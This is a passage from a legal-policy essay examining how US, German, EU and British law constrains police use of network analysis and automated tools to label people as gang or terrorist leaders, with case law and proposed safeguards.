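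The government's argument is strongest when a group is so dangerous that even peaceful help strengthens it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist organisations training or expert advice, even to help them settle disputes lawfully. The Court held that Congress could reasonably conclude that such help frees resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. But it stressed that the law did not prohibit membership or independent advocacy. A network link that records a conversation therefore does not prove the crime, because prosecutors must show that the person knowingly provided support.

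These decisions concern punishment, but network analysis mostly happens long before anyone is punished. Law professor Katherine Strandburg addressed that earlier stage in *Freedom of Association in a Networked World* (2008). The Supreme Court had held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the numbers people dial, because they give them to the phone company. Strandburg argued that collecting and analysing such records can expose the members and structure of a political or religious group, even if the group is too informal to have a membership list. She wanted courts to treat such surveillance as a burden on freedom of association and to ask whether it was effective and no broader than necessary.

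Her proposal would make error rates part of the constitutional test, since a method that mostly flags innocent associations is hard to defend as effective. Getting a court to consider it is difficult. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of an Army programme that monitored civilian political activity said it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue without showing a more specific harm. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) later required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, but did not overturn *Smith*.

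### The memorandum on networks behind political violence

On September 25, 2025, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It followed the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and also cited attempts on Trump's life and attacks on immigration officers. Trump ordered the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate the networks, organisations and funders behind political violence, and to break up conspiracies before anyone is hurt. He also told the Treasury to trace the money.

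A group that plans an attack may well have organisers and financiers who stay away from the violence, and trying to identify them is legitimate. Following payments from a person who has committed a crime is the kind of suspect-based search Jonas and Harper recommended.

Civil liberties groups object mainly to how the memorandum describes the threat. It lists beliefs that it says are common among the perpetrators, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extreme views on migration, race and gender. Millions of peaceful people hold views that an official could classify this way. An analyst who used these beliefs to decide whom to include in a network would be starting from a pattern made up largely of protected speech, and very few of the people who fit it would be perpetrators.

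The government has also called antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. No American statute makes it a crime to support a domestic group merely because the president has given it that label. Knowingly giving material support to a group on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations is a crime, and in November 2025 the department added four militant groups in Europe to that list.

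NSPM-7 instructs agencies and does not itself punish anyone, so *Laird* makes it difficult to challenge before an agency takes a specific action, such as freezing an account or charging a donor. A group facing such action could cite *Claiborne Hardware* and *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not pressure companies to cut ties with a group as punishment for its advocacy. But neither decision would prevent an agent from drawing the network or keeping it on file.

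### When the government owes notice and a hearing

Due process applies only when the government takes away life, liberty or property, and damage to reputation alone does not qualify. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville, Kentucky, sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man never convicted of shoplifting. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because the police had damaged his reputation but had not changed his legal rights. A person whom the police call a gang leader generally has to show some loss beyond reputation to claim a right to a hearing.

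If a protected liberty or property interest is at stake, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of additional safeguards, and the burden on the government. Evidence about false attribution should matter more here than anywhere else in American law, but secrecy often leaves the person with no error rate to show the judge.

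People on the No Fly List lose the ability to fly. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that 13 Americans whom the government had listed without explanation had a right to know they were on the list, to receive reasons and to respond. The government changed its procedures, and in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the new version for the remaining plaintiffs. The court accepted that national security could justify withholding some of the reasons and evidence.

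People on the much larger terrorist watch list have fared worse. The list held about 1.2 million names in 2017, roughly 4,600 of them US citizens or permanent residents, and being on it can lead to long searches and questioning at airports and borders. In *Elhady v. Kable*, a Virginia judge ruled in 2019 that the process violated the rights of 23 citizens. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that delays and inconvenience did not amount to a loss of liberty and that the government had not made the plaintiffs' watch-list status public. Secrecy can therefore weaken a person's claim to a hearing, even though it also stops them from correcting a wrong listing.

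The government can also try to end a case by removing the person from the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents offered to take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. He sued. The government removed him in 2016 and later declared that it would not put him back based on the information it had at the time. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit to continue, because the declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in the future. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

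Agencies have a good reason to withhold their sources. If an agency tells a courier that it noticed his calls to a particular number, he will change phones and his employer may work out who talked. But this does not explain why a person cannot be told even the general accusation, such as that he is suspected of carrying messages for a certain group, and be allowed to answer it.

### The Alien Enemies Act rulings

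Deportation to El Salvador was a far greater loss than a delay at an airport. In *Trump v. J.G.G.*, decided on April 7, 2025, the Supreme Court held by five to four that each detainee had to file a habeas petition in the district where he was held. All nine justices agreed that people facing removal under the Alien Enemies Act must first have notice and a chance to go to court. A judge can consider what the Act means and whether the person is an alien enemy under it, so a detainee can argue that he never belonged to Tren de Aragua.

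Later that April, the government prepared to remove more men from a detention centre in Texas with about 24 hours' notice and no information on how to contest their removal. The Supreme Court stopped the flights, and on May 16, in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, it held by seven votes to two that such notice was inadequate. A day is too little time for a detainee to find a lawyer, let alone get records from Venezuela. On May 13, a federal judge in Pennsylvania had upheld the president's use of the Act but required 21 days' notice.

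In September 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled two to one that the gang's conduct was not an "invasion" or "predatory incursion", so the president could not use the Act against its members. The panel also accepted the seven days' notice that the government was by then offering. Later that month, the full court agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's ruling aside.

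The men already in El Salvador when the Supreme Court ruled had received no such chance. On December 22, 2025, Judge James Boasberg in Washington held that the government had denied due process to 137 men it had removed under the Act that March and ordered it to propose a way for them to contest their removal.

The government's position is strongest on the president's power. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on war and foreign affairs, and in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let the government remove a German under the same Act after the fighting had ended. The government's position is much weaker on the need for a hearing. Nationality is usually easy to prove from documents, but whether the men could be removed also depended on gang membership, which officers inferred from tattoos, phones and friends. Those inferences are far more likely to be wrong, which under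 *Mathews* is a reason to require more process.

### Whether the accused can examine the tool

A criminal defendant has stronger rights than a person on a watch list. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused and could affect the verdict or sentence. For example, a police analysis that ranked three other people above the defendant could help him rebut a claim that he ran the group.

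Courts disagree about how much prosecutors must disclose about face-recognition searches. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld a drug conviction even though the defendant had not received the other photographs that a search had returned. The court found that he had not shown that they would have changed the result of his trial. *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the state's highest court took the opposite approach, unanimously ordering prosecutors to give defendants information about the face-recognition tools used in investigations. The ruling matters for network analysis because it covers tools used to find a suspect, even if the prosecution never mentions them at trial.

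Companies that sell analytical software often object to disclosing how it works, claiming trade secrets. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused a murder defendant the source code of a program that interprets DNA mixtures. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the release of the same program's code under an order protecting its confidentiality. Companies have reason to worry that a competitor could copy their code, but a protective order addresses that risk, and the defendant may have no other way to find a fault in the program.

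When network analysis is used to label someone a leader, the code may matter less than the data, because anyone can calculate betweenness with free software. To show that D's score is meaningless, D's lawyer would need the list of links, the record behind each one, and the rule used to decide who was in the network. Trade secret law gives a company little basis for withholding the police's own records, although the police may want to protect informants who appear in them.

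A proposed rule on machine-generated evidence would help in some trials. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony in federal court to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert, except output from simple scientific instruments. The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, although the Justice Department had voted against it, and comments closed in February 2026. On the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

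Supporters of the rule want to stop lawyers from avoiding scrutiny by presenting a printout instead of a witness. Critics reply that the rule could encourage this by creating an official route for machine evidence with no expert to cross-examine. Both sides are arguing about evidence offered at trial. The federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to warrant applications or sentencing, two of the stages at which labeling someone a leader is most useful to the government.

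### Investigations that hide where they began

A defendant cannot ask to examine a tool if nobody reveals that the police used it. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police can use an AI tool to identify a suspect, then leave it out of the official account once they have found physical evidence. Parallel construction is the older name for hiding how an investigation began by giving it a second starting point. In 2013, Reuters reported that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to do this with tips from wiretaps and informants.

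In the Cleveland murder case, the detective told the judge who issued the warrant that police had "received an identification" from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence. But according to a brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert* from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), which supports the defendant, a face-recognition search had returned several photographs of several people. A network ranking could be misrepresented in the same way if police described an analyst's list of 20 possible leaders to a judge as "intelligence identified the defendant".

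Some officers apparently understand that disclosure could help the defense. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide on face recognition: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

The police have a respectable argument for not disclosing a lead. A gun found in a lawful search is the same evidence whether the first tip came from a neighbour, an informant or a program. Revealing every tip would expose sources and let defendants turn trials into arguments about evidence the jury did not have to rely on. This argument is strongest when the charge is possession of physical evidence found later. When the charge is leading a conspiracy, much of the later evidence may consist of conversations that investigators interpreted after the program had labelled one of the speakers a leader.

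### When a label is only a lead

Suppose that D is a cousin of both C and E, and that software identifies D as the likely leader of the two crews. Detectives start watching D without mentioning the software's score in any court document. They can follow D in public without a warrant or probable cause. They need a court order to get a continuing record of the numbers D calls, but a federal prosecutor can obtain one without probable cause by certifying that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation.

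D turns without signalling, and an officer pulls the car over. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a stop is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment if the police have probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic law, whatever their real motive. *Ybarra* and *Osorio* do not help D, because the legal reason for the stop is the turn. The government has not punished D for associating with anyone, which *Scales* and *Claiborne Hardware* would forbid. D has lost nothing that would require a hearing under *Elhady*, and Rule 707 does not apply because there is no evidence in court.

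Federal agencies already do something similar with other kinds of data. Laperruque describes a Border Patrol program that searches number-plate records for journeys that look suspicious and flags the vehicles for stops. Cushing (2026), in *probable cause*, quotes a 404 Media investigation which found that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. According to Laperruque, the real reason for such stops came out only through drivers' questions and court proceedings.

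Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), officers cannot prolong a traffic stop to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. If they prolong the stop, they may have to explain what they knew about D, which could reveal the score. A driver can also refuse a request to search the car, although many people agree.

Calderoni, Taipale and other supporters of these methods also recommend using a score as a lead, which is much less harmful than using it as proof. If the detectives watch D for a month, learn that D is just a cousin who goes to weddings, and close the file, D has lost some privacy and perhaps received a traffic ticket. Courts would struggle to supervise every such decision, and police would have few leads if each one had to meet the standard for an arrest.

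The people best placed to expose a bad lead are those against whom it produced no evidence. A defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence and, in New Jersey, can demand information about a face-recognition search. But a driver whom police release with a warning has no criminal case in which to do either, and usually has no reason to suspect that anything other than the turn signal led to the stop.

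## European and British law on automated suspicion

In the United States, police can rank D as a likely leader, watch D and stop D's car without a court ever examining the ranking. European law applies as soon as the police run personal data through an analysis program. Doing so interferes with the rights of the people whose data is processed, so the police need a law that permits and limits the analysis, even if they never stop or charge anyone.

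### The German judgment of 2023

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's analysis platform Gotham. The platform drew on three police databases, phone records, data extracted from seized phones and internal police messages. One of the databases was a case management system that included people who had reported a crime, witnessed one or been in a traffic accident. About 2,100 people had access to the platform. The police used it in around 14,000 cases a year, about 2,000 of them to avert a danger and the other 12,000 as a precaution against serious crimes that somebody might commit later.

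On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in *Automated data analysis* that Hesse's law was unconstitutional where it allowed the precautionary searches. It ruled the same way on a nearly identical law in Hamburg, which police had not yet used. The court left in place both states' power to analyse data to avert a danger.

Hesse had designed its law for data that the police already held lawfully, and Dempsey makes the same point in defence of connecting police records. The court accepted that detectives have always combined information from different files. But the older rules, which tie data to the purpose for which the police collected it, date from a time when people did the combining and could process only a limited amount. Software removes that limit and can build profiles of someone's movements, behaviour and relationships that no officer could assemble by hand.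 The court therefore treated the analysis as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification, in addition to the one for reusing the data.

How strong that justification must be depends on what the law lets the software do.

| What the law allows | What must justify it |
|---|---|
| Detailed profiles, open-ended searches for patterns, or ratings of how dangerous a person is | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
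| Less intrusive analysis, with limits on data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
| Only what officers could realistically have found by hand, or a search for dangerous places that produces no personal information | The ordinary rules on the purposes for which police may reuse data |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts that point to a type of incident, a foreseeable period and particular people. A recorded call about a weapons delivery next month might meet this standard, but police experience that gangs in a district often store weapons would not.

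Looking up D's name in several databases would fall near the bottom of the table. Ranking everyone in those databases by betweenness, without a starting suspect, would fall near the top, because the court regarded searches for "distinctive statistical features" as especially intrusive. A legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must restrict the methods in the statute itself and explicitly exclude self-learning systems. The court also considered the likelihood of errors, and the safeguards for correcting them, when assessing how severe the intrusion was. Evidence about false attribution is therefore directly relevant to whether a German police law is constitutional.

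### People drawn in by chance

Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone the police had documented was involved. That definition includes someone who reports a stolen bicycle. The police could also analyse lists of the phones that had connected to a particular mast, and a single request for such a list produces around 100,000 pieces of data.

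The court distinguished between searching a bystander's data and acting on the result. The intrusion is less severe if the software checks someone in seconds, finds no match and prompts no further action. It is much more severe if the analysis leads the police to investigate a person who did nothing to attract suspicion. Legislators can reduce this risk by limiting the analysis to data about suspects and people in close contact with them. This limit would protect the woman with the bicycle, but not the lawyer who speaks to two crews every week.

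The court did not decide whether Hesse and Hamburg had adequate safeguards for complex software and AI, or adequate rules on transparency and legal remedies, because the complainants had not argued those points in enough detail.

### New laws and the dispute over Palantir

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of state and federal legislation after the judgment and notes that complaints against two of the new laws have already reached the court. One is against Hesse's rewritten law. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), a statement to the court, criticises the law's vague provisions and openness to different methods. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil rights group, filed the other complaint, against Bavaria's law, in July 2025.

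Police in Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025, before state law allowed them to use its software. A committee of the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, recommended the necessary bill in October (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen*, 2025), and the parliament passed it in November. In a petition reply published by the Landtag, officials called Palantir's Gotham software a temporary solution until a European product was ready.

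Part of the dispute is about who controls the software. Kelber (2026), a former federal data protection commissioner, warns in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. Kelber wants open systems that independent experts can inspect and that are subject only to European law. Inspection could help expose a faulty method, but a European program would still produce false links from bad records.

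The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the federal police. Its bill of May 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), would let the BKA merge data across files, identify relationships between people and groups, classify them, and analyse their structure, which is essentially network analysis.

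The BKA would need specific facts suggesting that someone has committed a listed serious crime, or will commit one against certain weighty interests within a foreseeable time. It would have to train its staff, log the target of each analysis and prevent discriminatory algorithms. An automated decision based solely on the analysis could not directly harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them. But the BKA's president, deputy president or a legally qualified official could order an analysis without asking a court. The BKA could also target possible witnesses and victims, and people in more than fleeting contact with a suspect, unless their own interests outweighed the need for the analysis.

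The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) called the ministry's earlier drafts largely unconstitutional. Other critics disagree with the government about when the intrusion begins. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently pooling data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders is a serious intrusion even before anyone searches it, and that the laws set no time limits or thresholds for storing it. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, think legislators could reduce the intrusion by choosing carefully which databases to include, and find it hard to understand why they have done so little of this. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, says the federal drafts leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

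The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated the proposals in July 2026. Experts' views at a committee hearing that September ranged from support to complete opposition, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). On October 20 the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned. The federal government has told parliament that it had not decided which analysis software to buy for the two federal forces.

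### Do the limits slow investigations?

Police representatives say officers need automated data analysis tools. Dirk Peglow, who chairs the detectives' union BDK, complained after the 2023 judgment that further delay would leave officers fighting criminal and terrorist networks as they had 20 years earlier. The BDK's *Wenn Kriminalität digital wird, muss der Staat nachziehen* (2026) welcomes the federal proposals because complex criminal structures increasingly escape traditional methods. The reply to the Baden-Württemberg petition says that without such tools, some analyses would be impossible or take hours to days.

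The Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis can find evidence of planned crimes more effectively than less intrusive methods. If an attack is imminent, a delay of days could lead to deaths, but the court allows the most powerful analysis in those cases. The judgment mainly restricts precautionary searches, which made up about six of every seven uses in Hesse.

Supporters can reply that police need those searches to discover dangers they don't yet know about. Hesse cited the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while poor information sharing hampered the police. The case is a strong argument for connecting files but a weaker one for searching without a specific reason, because after the first few murders the police had a serious crime to investigate and grounds to expect more. The court's temporary rules for Hesse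 required roughly that. Investigators also spent years looking for links between the victims, most of them of Turkish origin, and organised crime. Software that found more of the victims' contacts might have strengthened that mistaken theory.

None of these arguments includes data comparing how many cases were solved, or how many people were wrongly investigated, with and without the software. They make it plausible that the limits cause delay, but they do not show how much delay, or how often a faster search would have found the right person.

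### The EU ruling on passenger data

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a government unit, which compares it with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Comparing names with a list of wanted people is a suspect-based search, and applying the criteria to every passenger is a pattern-based one.

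A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* on June 21, 2022. The court upheld the directive but limited the powers it gives to what is strictly necessary. Under the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country may apply the system to flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

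For the pattern-based search, the court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, highlights the court's reason, which is that a passenger cannot effectively challenge a match if nobody can tell why the program produced it. The criteria must also take account of circumstances that count in a person's favour. If the same rule applied to leader labels, a program that counted D's calls to two crews would also have to factor in that D is a lawyer.

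*Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that the directive already required staff to review every match individually by non-automated means. The court added that countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and that authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the program's. If a case reaches court, the judge and the person concerned must generally be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them.

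The ruling cites figures from 2018 and 2019, when reviewers rejected at least five of every six people whom the automated searches had identified. By the reviewers' judgment, the searches' precision was therefore at most about 17 percent. This is some of the best evidence that human review can remove many false matches in routine work. But the reviewers may also have rejected some real targets or accepted some innocent people, and the figures combine simple name matches with matches to the criteria.

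Governments also had objections. In a paper on how to respond to the ruling, the presidency of the Council of the EU said there appeared to be "strong operational reasons" to keep applying the directive to flights within the EU.

### Article 11 and the word "solely"

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 sets data protection rules for police across the EU. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can permit such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene. The directive also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions.

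If software put D on a no-fly list without any human decision, Article 11 would clearly apply. If an analyst looked at D's score for 20 seconds and clicked "approve", the police could argue that the decision was not solely automated. Experiments on human reviewers suggest that such an analyst could easily miss a plausible error, so human review may not provide the protection that Article 11 is meant to give.

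A ruling on credit scores may narrow this gap. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned the EU's general data protection law, whose wording is similar but not identical to that of Article 11. If judges applied the same reasoning to the police, an agency could not avoid the rule by having an officer routinely approve whatever the software suggested. The rule would probably still not cover an analyst who used the score only to decide which file to read first.

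### What the AI Act prohibits and regulates

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as behaviour or movements. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

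The word "already" suggests that police need the facts before they use AI. If they find drugs and a ledger in D's flat, they can use AI to help assess D's role. They should not be able to start with an AI score and then treat that score as the fact that justified using AI.

Many other police systems are high-risk, including AI that profiles people while police are detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the new German analysis tools will usually be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and state how accurate the system is. Police forces must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must also keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it.

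These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make many older systems comply. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security or military purposes, so an intelligence agency's version of SKYNET could be exempt.

The duty to state accuracy is useful, but the reported figure could mislead. The provider of a tool like the Infinito model could truthfully report an overall accuracy that is high mainly because leaders are rare. The Act requires providers to name the measure they use, but not to publish precision at the base rate the police will face.

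### Would a betweenness ranking be banned?

Suppose police have evidence, such as seizures, payments and recorded calls, that 40 people trafficked drugs. An analyst enters their confirmed contacts into a program that ranks the 40 people by betweenness, and uses the ranking to decide whom to investigate as a possible leader.

The ban would probably not apply because the police already have facts linking each person to a crime. They are assessing roles in existing offences, not predicting new ones from a profile.

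The ranking might not be high-risk either, because it might not count as AI under the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Betweenness is a fixed formula that a person could calculate by hand.

The answer changes with the software and the people in the network:

| Use | Likely status under the AI Act |
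|---|---|
| A fixed formula ranks the 40 suspects by betweenness | Neither banned nor high-risk, because it is probably not AI |
| AI reads the suspects' messages, infers who gives orders and ranks them | High-risk, because it profiles people during an investigation |
| AI predicts which of the suspects' friends will commit crimes, using only a profile of their contacts | Banned |

The first ranking can be wrong about D whether or not the program counts as AI. Data protection law would still cover the simple formula, and the German limits would also apply if the police ran it on a merged platform.

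The boundary between the second and third rows may be hard to enforce. For example, a list of "known suspects" might come from a gang database in which some people appear only because an officer saw them with gang members. Calling them suspects does not provide the objective facts that the exception requires. A regulator would have to read the files behind the list, much as California's auditors did with CalGang.

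### Automated police decisions in Britain

The AI Act does not bind British police. Their main rules on automated decisions are in the Data Protection Act 2018, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended. The 2025 Act became law on June 19, 2025, and its new rules on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026.

Previously, the police could not make a significant decision that was solely automated unless a law required or authorised it. Now they generally can, with tighter restrictions if the decision uses sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or biometric identifiers. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or a similarly serious effect. It is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. That is a better test than whether somebody clicked a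 button to approve the decision, but ministers can make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

The police must normally tell the person about the decision, let them respond and challenge it, and provide human intervention. They can withhold these safeguards where necessary to avoid, for example, obstructing an investigation or endangering public security, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. So the people the police label may depend entirely on a reviewer they never meet. It is also unclear whether a decision to look more closely at someone is significant enough to trigger the safeguards.

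The 2025 Act also ends a requirement for police to record why they consulted or disclosed personal data in their automated systems. The government estimated that its changes would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year. The German court thought written reasons essential for checking precautionary data analysis, although typing one for every routine search is tedious and officers may enter something meaningless. Without a recorded reason, the log may show only who searched for a wrongly labelled man and when.

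Britain also remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights held that police had violated the privacy of a peaceful campaigner in his nineties by keeping entries about him in an extremism database. The entries recorded his attendance at protests, some of which had involved violence by others, but he had never been violent. The case supports limiting how police keep records of people's associations, even if they never use those records to make automated decisions.

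### Gang associations in joint enterprise trials

A network link can also help to convict someone. Under the English law of joint enterprise, a court can convict a person of a crime that somebody else physically carried out. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to assist or encourage the crime. Foreseeing that a friend might stab someone can be evidence of that intention but is no longer enough by itself. The court said that association and presence are likely to be very relevant but do not necessarily prove assistance or encouragement.

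Prosecutors sometimes have good reasons to present evidence about gangs. If five men attack a stranger, a feud between two groups may explain the motive, and phone records may show that the attackers arranged to meet. In *R v Lewis* (2014), a case about shots fired at police during riots in Birmingham, the Court of Appeal allowed evidence of gang association. Judges must consider whether such evidence is relevant to an important issue, whether there is proper evidence that the gang exists, what the evidence shows about the defendant's connection to the gang, and whether admitting the evidence would be unfair.

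*Myers v The Queen* (2015), a Privy Council appeal from Bermuda, deals with police officers who testify as gang experts. An officer with enough knowledge can explain a gang's territory, signs and rivalries, but cannot use that expertise to present second-hand reports about a particular defendant as established facts. By the same reasoning, an analyst could explain what betweenness measures in a network chart, but the prosecution would still need proper evidence of the contacts behind D's score.

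Even an accurate chart may do little to show intent. Suppose D phones both crews an hour before one of their members kills a rival. The chart would show the same two lines whether D was urging them on or begging them to stay at home. If the jury has already heard that D is "central to the gang", it may find it easier to believe that D was urging them on. The content of the calls, or what D did afterwards, would be much better evidence.

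For *Dangerous Associations* (2016), Patrick Williams and Becky Clarke surveyed about 250 prisoners convicted in joint enterprise cases. Around 79 percent of those from ethnic minorities said the prosecution had described them as gang members, compared with 39 percent of white prisoners. The respondents were not a random sample, and some may have been gang members, so the survey does not show how many labels were wrong. The difference is still large enough to justify checking whether prosecutors apply the label consistently to similar groups, especially when the evidence for membership comes from police lists like London's former Gangs Matrix.

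## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

Police may act on the label "central to the gang" for months before a judge decides whether a jury may hear it. Most proposed safeguards would apply before that decision, some of them before anyone draws a network. There is little evidence on how well these safeguards work. Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo, who favour network analysis, acknowledged in 2018 that there had been few formal evaluations of police interventions based on it.

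One way to compare the proposals is to apply each to the same mistake. Suppose D, who connects the two crews in the seven-person network, is a defence lawyer for C and E. D has the highest betweenness, so an analyst labels D a "likely leader". The police have D's identity right and the calls took place, so this is a role error.

### Deciding who goes into the network

The main American rule on whose details police may enter in an intelligence database is a federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009). It covers systems that agencies use to share criminal intelligence and that receive certain federal grants. An agency may keep intelligence about a person only if it has reasonable suspicion that they are involved in crime, which means enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is a "reasonable possibility" of involvement. Someone must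 review each record within five years, and anyone who decides to keep it must sign, date and explain that decision.

When officials revised the rule, one respondent argued that information should only have to be necessary and relevant to an agency's lawful purposes. The Office of Justice Programs' *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) rejects this because the records could spread across the country and the people in them could not see or challenge them. The office also thought the stricter threshold would help the police, because agencies would not waste time on vague entries.

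Representing a suspect does not create reasonable suspicion, so the rule should stop an agency from opening a shared file on D. But D's name can still appear in C's file. Officials once excluded even a suspect's companions and relatives unless they were suspects themselves, which made the systems less useful. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (1998) allows such names if the file includes a disclaimer that they carry no criminal connotation. Police may not use the entry by itself as grounds for a file on the person named. This would work well for D if the disclaimer stays with the name when an analyst exports the data to a table of links.

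The rule also has a large gap, because it does not apply to files an agency keeps for its own use or to equipment for analysing phone records. A police force could therefore calculate D's score internally and would have to meet the threshold only before putting D in a shared system.

CalGang's operators had agreed to follow the rule, but state auditors found in 2016 that nearly a quarter of the entries they checked lacked adequate support. Nobody can tell whether the figure would have been higher without the rule, because there is no similar database that operated without it to compare.

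### Grading sources and separating suspects from others

British police grade each piece of intelligence before using it. The person submitting a report marks the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. They also grade how the source knows the information, from first-hand knowledge to a report the officer suspects is false, and add a code for sharing.

West Midlands Police's draft *Operating Principles for Network Analyses* (2021) limits the force's network software to intelligence from reliable sources. However, a case study for a separate violent-crime dashboard used all intelligence, whatever its grade, according to minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2021).

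Grading can prevent link errors that begin as rumours or malicious tips, but police lose anonymous reports, which they normally grade as untested and which may be the only information about a boss whom witnesses fear. Grading would not help D, because phone records are a reliable source. West Midlands Police reasoned that using only reliable sources lets analysts make recommendations "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but analysts could not be that certain about D's role.

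Separate categories for suspects, victims and bystanders address the problem more directly. Dempsey, who sat on the West Midlands ethics committee, wants police to agree in advance whether a network may include victims and witnesses as well as suspects and convicted offenders. But the categories can overlap. The West Midlands software maps child sexual exploitation and "county lines" gangs, which often use children to move drugs, and a child may be both a victim and an offender.

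Marking each person's category on a network map can prevent misreadings. Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo describe a map from Stockton, California, for which analysts started with two identified gang members and used arrest records to find everyone within two steps of them. None of the other 42 people was an identified gang member, and analysts marked them as "non-gang associates". At least two of the 42 had more links than one of the original pair, so without that label a reader could easily have taken the best-connected associates for senior members.

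A category for lawyers, relatives and other people with an ordinary reason for contact would probably be the easiest way to catch the mistake about D. Somebody would have to check D's profession and keep the entry up to date. Analysts should keep D in the network and use the category as a reason to ask what the contact was for, because a corrupt lawyer can carry a boss's orders.

### Making the analysis show its doubts

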